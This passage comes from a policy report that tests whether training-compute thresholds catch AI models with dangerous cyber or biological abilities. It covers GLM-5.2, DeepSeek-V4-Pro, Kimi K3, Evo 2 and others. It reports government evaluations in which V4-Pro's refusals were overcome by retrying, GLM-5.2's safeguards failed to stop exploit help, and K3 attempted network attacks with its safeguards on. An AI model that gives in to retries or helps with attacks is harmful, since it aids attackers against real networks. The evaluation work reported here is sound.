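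The match between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex is a problem for a compute line. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity and restricted it accordingly. If OpenAI was right, a downloadable model had similar skill at short tasks four months later. If OpenAI was overcautious, both models are less worrying, and catching GPT-5.3-Codex is weaker evidence that the line works. GLM-5.2's weaker result on the long attack may justify treating the two models differently.

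A similar level of skill is also more dangerous in an open model, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

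The open models were also cheaper. One run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which side of 10^25 these two models are on. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, the same size as GLM-5. If Zhipu built GLM-5.2 from GLM-5's weights, further training would have had to use 46% as much compute as GLM-5's pre-training to reach the European line. That is possible but a lot, so GLM-5.2 is probably below the line.

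V4-Pro's pre-training ended 3% short of the line, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes two practices that make it harder to tell which side the model falls on. When the training loss spiked, DeepSeek went back to an earlier point and repeated some steps, so its chips did more computation than 33 trillion tokens imply. During reinforcement learning, the model also graded attempts at tasks that have no simple check, and DeepSeek trained it to grade better. The Commission's exception for auxiliary models is unclear about this case.

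Both models are far below the American line of 10^26 operations. With 40 billion active parameters, GLM-5.2 would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach it.

UK AISI's test covered only cyber abilities, and the institute says that its results can't be used to draw inferences about other capabilities. They don't show, for example, that GLM-5.2 is also four to seven months behind in biology. The institute also says that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It adds that its testers probably underestimated the open models slightly because they didn't tune their methods to those models.

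### Kimi K3 and the 32-step attack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

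K3 did less well on a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They disabled the American models' safeguards but left K3's on, and K3 still attempted the attacks.

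K3's training compute is probably above 10^25, based on the estimates given earlier. It is almost certainly below 10^26, because a model with 104 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion pre-training tokens to reach that level, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3 is therefore probably above the European line but below the lines set by California, New York and Illinois.

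Some models below both lines seem correctly placed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is built on K2, which took 3.0 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but that it trailed the leading American models and was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 at cyber tasks.

### Biological design models

Language models might be dangerous because they can do so many things. Biological design models are the clearest example of systems that might be dangerous without such broad abilities. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can predict how changing a sequence will affect its function or propose new sequences, but they can't write a program or explain a procedure.

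President Biden's order set a separate line for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Several models passed it. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations by the company's count, nearly eleven times the line. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At one token per letter, the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the line.

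Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, and no compute line has covered it in practice. It is far below the European line, and the Commission's test for a general-purpose model requires that the model can generate language, images or video. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no separate line for biology. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

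The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that chatbots might increase the number of people who can cause harm, while biological design tools might increase the worst harm that skilled people could cause. On that argument, a trial with novices is almost no help in judging the risk from Evo 2, because its likely users are already experts.

Sceptics reply that someone still has to make and test a proposed sequence, that many proposals fail, and that the people able to do this already have other methods. The same models are also useful for medicine and basic research.

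In 2025, scientists used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the genomes worked. This doesn't show that the models could do the same for viruses that infect people. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data for safety reasons, but that precaution weakens once the parameters are public, because other people can continue the training with different data.

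The threshold of 10^23 operations was a poor filter. It covered ESM3, for which nobody has published a finding of dangerous ability, and would have missed a small tool such as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn. It was also too low to exempt small institutions, since 10^23 operations cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which many university departments can afford. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other kinds of regulation to address some of them. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA would be one example, since they apply whatever model a person used.

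### Sorting the cases

In the table, "precaution" means the developer made the determination because it could not rule the ability out. "Disputed" means specialists disagree about whether the model is dangerous at all. The models are examples, so their proportions can't be used to estimate how often each error occurs.

| Model | Training compute | Strongest published finding | At 10^25 | At 10^26 |
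|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | help with biological and other weapons (precaution) | caught rightly | uncertain |
| ChatGPT agent | unknown | High in biology and chemistry (precaution) | probably caught rightly | unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | unknown | High in cybersecurity (precaution) | probably caught rightly | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | unknown | completed a simulated network attack | probably caught rightly | unknown |
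| GPT-6 Astra | unknown | Critical in cybersecurity | caught rightly | probably caught rightly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | unknown | determination on chemical and biological weapons | probably caught rightly | unknown |
| Kimi K3 | unknown | completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts | probably caught rightly | almost certainly missed |
| GLM-5.2 | unknown; GLM-5 took 6.8 × 10^24 | matched GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks | probably missed | missed |
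| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks | too close to call | probably left out rightly |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | none | caught needlessly | caught needlessly |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | none | caught needlessly | left out rightly |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | none | caught needlessly | left out rightly |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | at least 3.0 × 10^24 | behind leading models in cyber tests | probably left out rightly | left out rightly |
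| Evo 2 | about 2.2 × 10^24 | helped design working viruses of bacteria | disputed | disputed |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | none | disputed | disputed |
| MegaSyn | far below either line | proposed toxic molecules | missed | missed |

The table's second column is its weakest. Of the five models whose developers made a determination, only Opus 4 has even an outside estimate of its compute, and that estimate is speculative. For ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 5.5, "probably" is based on the developers' resources and the usual size of leading models. That reasoning can't reliably show whether a model is above or below 10^26, because GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

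Many older models also lack compute estimates. Of the 33 on Epoch AI's list, eight have no figure and only nine have one that Epoch rates as high-precision. For some of the others, its researchers estimated compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the European line.

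These estimates also run into the circularity described earlier. A strong model trained with relatively little compute would be estimated to have used far more, so a dangerous model below the line would appear in the table as above it. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because they also use extra compute when answering. Nearly all of the models with a determination are reasoning models.

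The notifications that the European Commission receives should eventually give its officials many of the figures that outsiders lack for closed models. Unless they ask, the officials will still lack figures for GLM-5.2 and any other model whose provider considers it below the threshold.
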